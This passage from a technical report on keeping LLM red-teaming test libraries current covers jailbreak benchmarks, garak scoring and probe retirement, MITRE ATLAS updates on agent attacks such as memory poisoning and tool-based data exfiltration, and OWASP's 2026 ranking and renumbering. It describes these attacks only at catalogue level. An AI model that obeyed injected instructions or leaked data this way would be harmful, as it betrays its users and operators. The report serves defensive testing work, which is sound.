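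Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the set without any of its original prompts. Only four of the 45 pairs of models changed order (a rank correlation of 0.82), so a rebuilt set gives roughly the same ranking. They didn't test whether rebuilding restores a set that has weakened over the years, and their targets, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Rebuilding takes little human work but a lot of computing. Even a reduced version of one attack program's search would have taken more than a week on a data-centre GPU, so they shortened it further.

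### Hidden sets and scheduled replacement

A team can keep its test prompts secret so that developers can't train on them, but then outsiders can't check the prompts for mistakes or repeat the test, so they have to trust whoever keeps them. Each run on a model hosted by another company also risks exposing the prompts, which may end up in that company's logs. A secret set therefore lasts longest if the team runs it rarely, or only on models it hosts itself. Even a set that never leaks will become less relevant as attackers change their methods.

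Replacing the prompts on a schedule keeps them relevant but makes results harder to compare over time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, measures a "resilience gap", the increase in unsafe replies when a request comes with a jailbreak. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them, a gap of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in version 0.5. According to the paper, the smaller gap should not be read as an improvement, because the new version has different models, seeds, attacks and judges. Running both versions on the same few models would show how much of the difference comes from the benchmark itself.

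The resilience gap was negative for three of the models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies with the jailbreaks than without them. The jailbreaks may have become so familiar that they now make a refusal more likely. If so, an attacker would do better to ask directly, and these jailbreaks have lost most of their value as tests of those models.

A team can also measure how much it costs to find a new attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searches for universal jailbreaks, defined as techniques that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for the latest Claude and GPT models, or for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so it gives only a minimum cost for those. This is consistent with the 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, because a model can fail often without any single technique reaching that threshold. A search cost should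 stay useful longer than a list of prompts, but it still depends on the searchers' skill and the techniques they start with.

### Scores relative to other models

When a tester can't tell whether a success rate is high for its time, a comparison with other current models helps. The scanner garak does this with a group of reference models that it calls a "bag". According to garak's *Calibration* page, the developers choose recent models from three size ranges, with no more than two from any provider, and prefer open-weight models because they are easier to test. For each combination of probe and detector, garak then calculates a Z-score:

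$$Z = \frac{\text{target's pass rate} - \text{average pass rate of the bag}}{\text{standard deviation of the bag's pass rates}}$$

Suppose an application resists 60% of a probe's attempts, and the reference models average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its Z-score is +2, which is much better than average. A year later, a newer bag of reference models averages 70% with the same spread, and the Z-score drops to −1, although the application hasn't changed. The team can see from this that its application has fallen behind, but it can't use the score to find out whether a repair worked. The developers acknowledge that old reference models make the comparison too easy, while changing them often makes it hard to compare runs.

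A good Z-score can also hide a bad result if every model in the bag did badly, so garak's reports show absolute and relative scores side by side, as its *Reporting* page explains. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* page describes how users can also get a single score from 1 to 5, which is calculated using the worse of the absolute and relative grades for each combination of probe and detector. The developers do not intend any of garak's scores to be stable over time, and they expect this one to get worse with newer versions even if the target stays the same. They recommend comparing it only between runs with the same version and configuration, and garak prints a checksum that helps users detect a mismatch.

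### When to retire a test

Old tests cost money to run and can lower an average without adding information. garak sorts its probes into tiers by importance, and the lowest, Tier 9, is for probes that are duplicated, deprecated, fluctuating or not adversarial. Users can normally ignore them. NVIDIA's *probe reference* lists two probes in this tier that check whether a model will output standard test codes for antivirus software and spam filters. The probes stay in the software, so users can still run them.

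Duplication is a clear reason to retire a prompt, but fluctuating results are a more doubtful one. Results that vary at random are a nuisance, but a prompt that works on some models and fails on others may be what a team needs to tell two releases apart.

A low success rate alone isn't enough reason to drop a test. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected prompt injections from live web pages and tried them on several classes of model. The injections worked in 4.2% of trials on small models and 0.6% (5 of 800) on closed-source ones. A team that looked only at success rates would drop these tests, even though real attackers have planted the injections where an assistant might read them.

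A reasonable rule would be to remove a prompt from the routine run if it has failed on several current models for three releases in a row and no longer appears in attack records. Each check needs enough tries to catch an attack that works only occasionally. The team should archive the prompt and run it again after a major change to the model or application. Fable 5.1's relapse is a good reason to rerun it after smaller updates too.

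### A fixed core and a rotating part

No single test set can be both current and comparable over many years, so a team can keep two and report them separately. One is a fixed core, whose prompts, judge and number of tries stay the same. The other is a rotating set of recent attacks, which the team replaces on a schedule. At each replacement, the team runs the outgoing and incoming prompts on the same release.

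Suppose the results for three releases look like this:

| Release | Fixed core | Rotating set A | Rotating set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 35% | Not yet written |
| 2 | 12% | 33% | 48% |
| 3 | 11% | Retired | 40% |

Between the first two releases, the attack success rate fell by eight points on the core but by only two on set A, perhaps because the developer worked mainly on well-known attacks. The overlap on release 2 shows that set B is harder than set A, so a report that gave only the rotating result would show a jump from 35% to 48% and wrongly suggest that the application had become less safe. On release 3, the rate hardly changed on the core but fell by eight points on set B, so the application probably improved against newer attacks.

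Subtracting the 15-point difference between sets A and B from all later results to draw one continuous line would assume that set B is harder by the same amount on every release. That is unlikely, because a defence can stop one kind of attack and leave another untouched. The overlap requires one extra run of the old set at each replacement. The core also needs replacing eventually, because once almost none of its attacks succeed, it can still reveal a relapse but not further improvement. The team can then run the old and new cores together for several releases before dropping the old one from the main report.

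## How MITRE and OWASP revise their catalogues, and what each revision breaks

A team can keep a core set of tests unchanged for years, but the labels on those tests go out of date when MITRE or OWASP revises its catalogue. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, and each new technique lowers the coverage of a library that hasn't changed. OWASP publishes new editions less often, but its 2026 edition renumbered most of the list, so an old result can appear under the wrong risk.

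### How attacks get into ATLAS

Outsiders can propose additions to ATLAS, and Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has built new workflows for submitting techniques, mitigations, case studies and other updates. According to MITRE's instructions for its data repository, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the ATLAS website automatically checks each uploaded case study against a schema, a formal description of the fields the file should have. The check catches missing fields and malformed files, but a person still has to judge whether the incident happened as described.

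A new case study can change the catalogue in two ways. If the attackers did something that no existing technique describes, MITRE has to write a new entry or broaden an old one. If they used a technique that had previously worked only in research or exercises, its maturity level can rise to "realized". ATLAS users can now filter the matrix by maturity, so a team might decide to test only realized techniques. That team should recheck the levels at every release, because its list of required tests can grow even when no techniques are added. It may also miss techniques that attackers already use in unreported incidents.

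Most of the attacks on AI agents that ATLAS added in 2025 came with version 5.0.0 in September. MITRE developed that version with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. MITRE lists seven new techniques and eight new sub-techniques. They include planting false material in an agent's memory, changing its configuration, stealing credentials from that configuration and using the agent's own tools to send data out.

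The same release renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". A library that stores only names would lose the link between old and new results, but one that stores identifiers should keep it, because MITRE presents the change as an update to an existing technique.

### The OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026, MITRE tried a faster way of turning incidents into catalogue entries, using attacks that involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how a MITRE team mapped the attackers' behaviour in several incidents to ATLAS, drew the steps as a flow, and then looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on.

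AI Era, a reference site, says the investigation produced seven new techniques and one case study, AML.CS0050, about OpenClaw control interfaces that their owners had left exposed. The investigation is probably the "Rapid Response Report" that Cunningham and Dotter call the first of its kind for ATLAS. They say the new process should give defenders guidance sooner after a major incident.

Chokepoints are a good place to start writing tests. Suppose attackers have four ways into an agent, and all four require the agent to use a tool without asking its owner. A test of that step is relevant to all four. But these chokepoints come from incidents with a single product, OpenClaw, and attacks on an agent with a different design might not need the same steps.

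### Counting techniques by release

The number of techniques in ATLAS has more than tripled since 2021:

| Release | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 2.2.0 | October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 57 |

The first three rows come from MITRE's update notes, including those for June 2021 and October 2021. For the 2026.05 release, the tactic and technique counts come from MITRE's data file. CyberDefenders reports the number of case studies and a total of about 170 techniques and sub-techniques. Subtracting the techniques from that total leaves about 69 sub-techniques.

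Counts from other companies conflict. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, from November 2025, and mentions further additions in version 5.4.0, from February 2026. LatticeFlow's summary of ATLAS gives 84 for version 5.4.0. Both could be right only if MITRE removed as many techniques as it added between the two versions. AI Era warns that its version numbers and counts come mostly from Vectra AI, so several sites with the same figure may all have copied it from one vendor. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, reports 170, apparently because it includes sub-techniques.

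These differences greatly affect coverage figures. A library with tests for 40 techniques covered 61% of ATLAS in September 2025 and 40% of the May 2026 release. Including sub-techniques, for a total of 170, lowers the figure to 24%. Anyone reporting coverage should therefore name the release and say whether the total includes sub-techniques.

The 2026.05 release came out on 27 May. On a monthly schedule, several more should have followed by October, so a team should check the version number in its own copy of the data before quoting a count.

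### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

OWASP based its earlier lists on practitioners' judgement. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 project, told ReversingLabs that in 2026, for the first time in three years, the project had enough incident data to influence the decision. Wilson and his co-lead, Kyriakos Lambros, give the fullest account of the method in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), which they present as their own exploratory analysis, separate from the official guide.

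The analysis started with 7,714 records from three public databases of software vulnerabilities and from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI. Of these, 6,639 had a usable label. Three language models read each record and assigned it to one of 20 candidate risks, or marked it as out of scope. The candidates were the ten risks from 2025, six new ones, and four narrower ones that OWASP planned to merge into the existing ten. A statistical model then corrected the totals for the language models' errors.

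Separately, about 29 practitioners scored the importance of each candidate. Lambros and Wilson put the votes and the incident rates on a common scale, measured in standard deviations from the average, and combined them:

$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times \text{vote} + 0.25 \times \text{incidents}$$

With these weights, a risk that scores one standard deviation below another in the vote must score three standard deviations above it in the incident data to tie overall.

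The incident data had even less influence than the 25% suggests. For three of the ten published risks (Data and Model Poisoning, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Unbounded Consumption), Lambros and Wilson used the vote alone because they couldn't estimate how many incidents the classifiers had missed. They also report that 2,394 of the 6,639 records were out of scope, for example because they concerned facial recognition or biased hiring software, which leaves 4,245 about the candidate risks. But they later say that the 2026 classifier never used the out-of-scope label. If so, many irrelevant records went into the totals.

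A small group therefore had most of the influence on the order. OWASP credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the 2026 guide as a whole, but about 29 contributed to the survey.

The published list also differs from the ten highest-scoring candidates. Practitioners ranked persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that an agent keeps between sessions, fourth out of 20. They ranked attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, seventh. OWASP left both off the list and kept Misinformation, which came 13th. The 2026 edition contains the same ten risks as the 2025 edition in a new order, with one renamed. A library organised only by OWASP number could easily overlook memory poisoning, which has had its own ATLAS entry since September 2025.

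The votes and the incident data agreed only weakly (weighted kappa 0.20, 90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), and chance alone could explain the agreement. Lambros and Wilson still call the practitioners' ranking robust, because the result held when they tried four other classifiers. But changing the classifier can only change the incident ranking, so this test doesn't measure the quality of the vote. Three of those four classifiers also seem to be the same models that originally labelled the records.

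In Lambros and Wilson's model, prompt injection had a 99% chance of finishing in the top three of OWASP's 2026 list. The headline of Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which claims that the top risk "almost didn't make it", is therefore misleading. Prompt injection's first place is less secure, because a simpler way of combining the same votes and incidents puts Sensitive Information Disclosure first.

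### Why prompt injection has few recorded incidents

Prompt injection came first in the vote and 12th in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson suggest that the rankings differ because developers know about prompt injection and defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed and get reported, while practitioners still worry about how many applications are exposed. This is plausible, but under-reporting and classifier error could produce the same difference.

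There is good reason to suspect under-reporting because of where the data come from. About 95% of the labelled records come from vulnerability databases, which mainly list flaws in software that other people install and patch. These databases can list a flaw that no attacker has ever used, so fewer successful attacks wouldn't necessarily mean fewer entries. But when a company's own chatbot follows an instruction hidden in an email, there is usually no product for a database to list, and the company may never notice. So many prompt injections would be missing from these records even if nobody had any defences.

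Classifier error could also have lowered the rank. To estimate the real number of incidents, one multiplies the number of records under a label by the classifier's precision and divides by its recall:

$$\text{estimated incidents} = \text{labelled records} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Precision for prompt injection was 93%, one of the two highest, so most records under that label belong there. The true number of incidents depends mainly on how many injections ended up under other labels. If 100 records have the label, there would be about 116 real incidents at 80% recall and about 233 at 40%.

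Some records are almost certainly in the wrong category, because each could have only one label and attackers often use injection to get confidential data. Lambros and Wilson say the classifier struggled to separate prompt injection from the exposure of hidden instructions, since many incidents involve both. In a later comparison, they also found that it put too many records under Sensitive Information Disclosure. As a further check, they classified 46 incidents that another OWASP group had already labelled, and matched only 26% of that group's labels. After all the corrections, the 90% interval for prompt injection's rank in the incident data runs from 4th to 18th, so the gap between the vote and the data may be much smaller than it looks.

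Each explanation makes a prediction that somebody could check:

| Explanation | What a researcher would find if it were right |
|---|---|
| Defence effect | Logs with many blocked injections, and fewer successes on defended applications than on similar undefended ones |
| Under-reporting | Audits of companies that turn up injections missing from every public database |
| Classifier error | Injections among a random sample of records with other labels, when a person rereads them |

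Lambros and Wilson had a reviewer check 1,200 records by hand, which partly measures the classifier error. They have no data on attempted attacks, so the defence effect remains a guess. That guess also fits poorly with CAISI's contest, where people hijacked agents built on all 13 models tested, though they made far more attempts than most real attackers would. Under-reporting seems the most likely main cause.

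The low incident count for prompt injection therefore doesn't justify cutting a team's tests for it, nor should the team double its misinformation tests because that risk ranked second in the incident data. Much of the misinformation ranking comes from news reports about deepfakes, and nobody measured how accurately the classifiers labelled those reports.

### The same number for a different risk

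OWASP uses a risk's rank as its identifier, so a change in the order also changes the labels. Eight of the ten numbers have a new meaning in the 2026 edition:

| Risk, under its 2026 name | 2025 number | 2026 number | What the 2025 number means now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | The same risk |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 | The same risk |
| Supply Chain | LLM03 | LLM04 | Excessive Agency |
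| Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | Supply Chain |
| Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | LLM10 | Data and Model Poisoning |
| Excessive Agency | LLM06 | LLM03 | Unbounded Consumption |
| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | LLM07 | LLM08 | Misinformation |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | LLM09 | Hidden Context Exposure |
| Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM07 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
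| Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | LLM06 | Improper Output Handling |

Some of this disruption achieved little. Lambros and Wilson decline to rank the last four risks on the 2026 list against one another because their results can't separate them. OWASP still had to list them in some order, and that order determines their identifiers. ATLAS avoids this problem because its technique identifiers don't depend on rank.

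Maiorano's June 2026 experiment concluded that LLM06, which then meant excessive agency, needed the full set of defences. In the August list, LLM06 means unbounded consumption, for which budget limits alone had eliminated the findings in the same experiment. A reader who looks up LLM06 in the August list might therefore spend months on defences that problem doesn't need.

Misreading other conclusions from the same experiment would be more dangerous, because it would give false reassurance. Maiorano credited budget limits with stopping LLM10, but that label now refers to improper output handling, which the experiment didn't test. The phrase filter had stopped LLM07, which now refers to misinformation, and a filter that looks for suspicious requests can't stop a model from answering a harmless question incorrectly.

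Charts of results over time can mislead in the same way. Suppose an application fails 12 of 100 tests for excessive agency in July and 1 of 100 tests for unbounded consumption in September. If the software files both results under "LLM06", the chart will show a drop from 12% to 1%, even though nobody has fixed the application.

People were mixing up editions even before August. *OWASP Top 10 LLM Vulnerabilities 2026*, a SecurityElites blog post from May, uses LLM06 for Sensitive Information Disclosure, as OWASP's first edition did. LLM06 has had three meanings since 2023. Lambros and Wilson themselves pair 2025 numbers with 2026 names. They report that the classifier was right about only 13% of the records it labelled LLM08, by which they mean vector and embedding weaknesses, but that category is LLM09 in the published list.

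### How tools keep old results readable

The simplest protection is to put the edition in every label, as Dreadnode does with LLM07:2025. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a shared format for security logs, has a field for the version of ATT&CK or ATLAS that a label refers to, according to documentation from Tenzir, a security data company. The format recommends the field but doesn't require it, so it will be empty in some logs.

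Neither promptfoo's OWASP identifiers nor garak's tags, such as owasp:llm01, include a year. A user can tell which edition a tool follows from the tests it selects for number 06. Tests for actions without permission mean the 2025 edition, tests for runaway use or cost mean the 2026 edition, and tests for leaked personal data would point to the first edition. This check is worth repeating after every update, because the tool's developers could change what an identifier means without changing its spelling.

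Changes to ATLAS affect promptfoo less, because its ATLAS page groups tests by tactic and the tactics rarely change. But this grouping also means that a promptfoo report won't show a new technique as a gap.

A team can also pin an edition, which means using one fixed copy of the catalogue until somebody decides to replace it. MITRE's instructions show developers how to add the ATLAS data to their software as a Git submodule, a link to one exact version of another project's files, so the data changes only when a developer updates the link. Pinning makes results comparable within a reporting period, but it's easy to leave a pin in place for too long. ThreatConnect's *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes* (2026) describe a threat intelligence product that moved from ATLAS 4.9.1 to 5.5.0 in July 2026. Until then, the product lacked the agent techniques from the previous September. Version 5.5.0 was already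 out of date by then, with 97 techniques when the May release had 101.

Readers of an old report need to look up what its labels meant at the time. For ATT&CK, they can use MITRE's *Version History*, which provides a permanent copy of the website for each past version and the dates when it was current. Anthropic identified ATT&CK version 18 as the source of the labels in its study of 13,873 actions by suspicious accounts, so readers can look them up. Old ATLAS data should also be retrievable, since the repository had 29 tagged versions by April 2026.

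When a team moves to a new edition, it should keep the original label on each old result and add the new one beside it. How much work this takes depends on the kind of change:

- **A new number for the same risk.** Software can translate LLM06:2025 to LLM03:2026 with the crosswalk above.
- **One entry replaced by another.** MITRE's ATT&CK data contains "revoked by" links from old entries to their replacements. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* used these links to bring labels from different years into line with one version.
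- **One entry split into several.** A person has to choose. When ATT&CK reorganised the sub-techniques for disabling security software, ThreatConnect told customers that their existing labels were still valid but that analysts should check them.
- **A wider definition.** Old tests for system-prompt leakage belong under Hidden Context Exposure, but that risk now also includes tool descriptions and policy text. The team needs new tests for those.

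Relabelling shouldn't change any verdict. A team can check this by recalculating its last report from the stored results under the new labels, without sending anything to the target. If the old report had 60 runs and six failures, the new one should have the same totals in different groups. The team should do this before it adds new tests, because otherwise it won't know whether a changed success rate comes from the labels or the tests.

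After that, the team can rerun the same tests to check whether the application itself has changed. OWASP says on the download page that its 2026 guide also maps its risks to ATLAS, but those mappings will go out of date sooner than the list. A team that uses them should record which ATLAS release it checked them against.

### A maintenance routine

No published routine seems to cover everything involved in keeping an attack library up to date. The routine below combines practices that organisations have documented with steps that follow from the evidence. Nobody appears to have tested those steps as a whole.

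| Step | What the team does | Documented practice | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reviews new ATLAS releases, incident records and papers | MITRE and OWASP use incidents to revise their catalogues; Jailbreak Foundry builds tests from papers | Using incident records to write tests |
| Removal of duplicates | Compares each candidate with existing probes | garak has a tier for duplicate probes | What to compare |
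| Validation | Checks that the test finds the weakness it is meant to find | Jailbreak Foundry compares its copies with published results | Trying incident-based tests on vulnerable and repaired copies |
| Labelling | Records the catalogue, edition and identifier | The log format described above has a version field | Allowing "no entry" as a label |
| Release | Gives the library a version number and lists the changes | MITRE does this for ATLAS | Releasing label changes separately from new tests |
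| Retirement | Moves old tests out of the routine run | garak keeps low-priority probes available | The conditions for retiring a test |

Between September 2025 and May 2026, ATLAS grew by about seven techniques and sub-techniques and three case studies a month, which one person could review in a day or two. Incident databases take more filtering. More than a third of OWASP's labelled records turned out to be irrelevant to LLM applications, so a keyword search alone isn't enough. Besides the four databases OWASP used, a team can look at the AI Incident Database, which collects real-world harms, and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which collects reports of weaknesses in AI systems. Vulnerability records are usually easier to turn into tests than news reports are, because they name the software and describe the flaw. An incident involving software the team uses shouldn't wait for the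 monthly review.

A single attack can have many names, so when checking for duplicates it's better to compare how the attack reaches the target, what it gets the target to do, and what would count as success. If all three match an existing probe, the new example is just another wording, and the team can add it to that probe. If the route is new, as when an injection arrives through a calendar invitation and the library covers only emails, the team should write a separate probe.

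**Validation.** A paper usually reports a success rate that the team can try to reproduce, but an incident report rarely does. To check a test based on an incident report, the team can build two copies of a small application, one with the weakness and one without. For the OpenClaw case study, the first copy would have a control interface that anyone can reach, and the second would require a login. If the test finds no fault in the vulnerable copy, the test is broken, and if it reports a fault in the repaired copy, its judge is bad. If the application contains a language model, the team needs to run the test several times on each copy.

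Two people should label each new probe separately from a written guideline, then discuss any differences. They need a "no entry" option, because otherwise they will force attacks such as persistent memory poisoning into the nearest OWASP risk. The team can keep a list of the probes without an entry to check against the next edition, and could submit some of them to MITRE.

Each release of the library should state which versions of the judge and of the MITRE and OWASP catalogues it uses. Label changes can go in a separate release from new or altered tests, so that users can tell which of the two caused a result to change.

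**Retirement.** Removing a catalogue entry isn't a reason to retire a test that still finds weaknesses or matches recorded attacks. OWASP dropped Model Theft as a separate entry after the first edition of its list, but attackers can still steal models. The team can keep the test under its old label, with the year, until it finds a better label.
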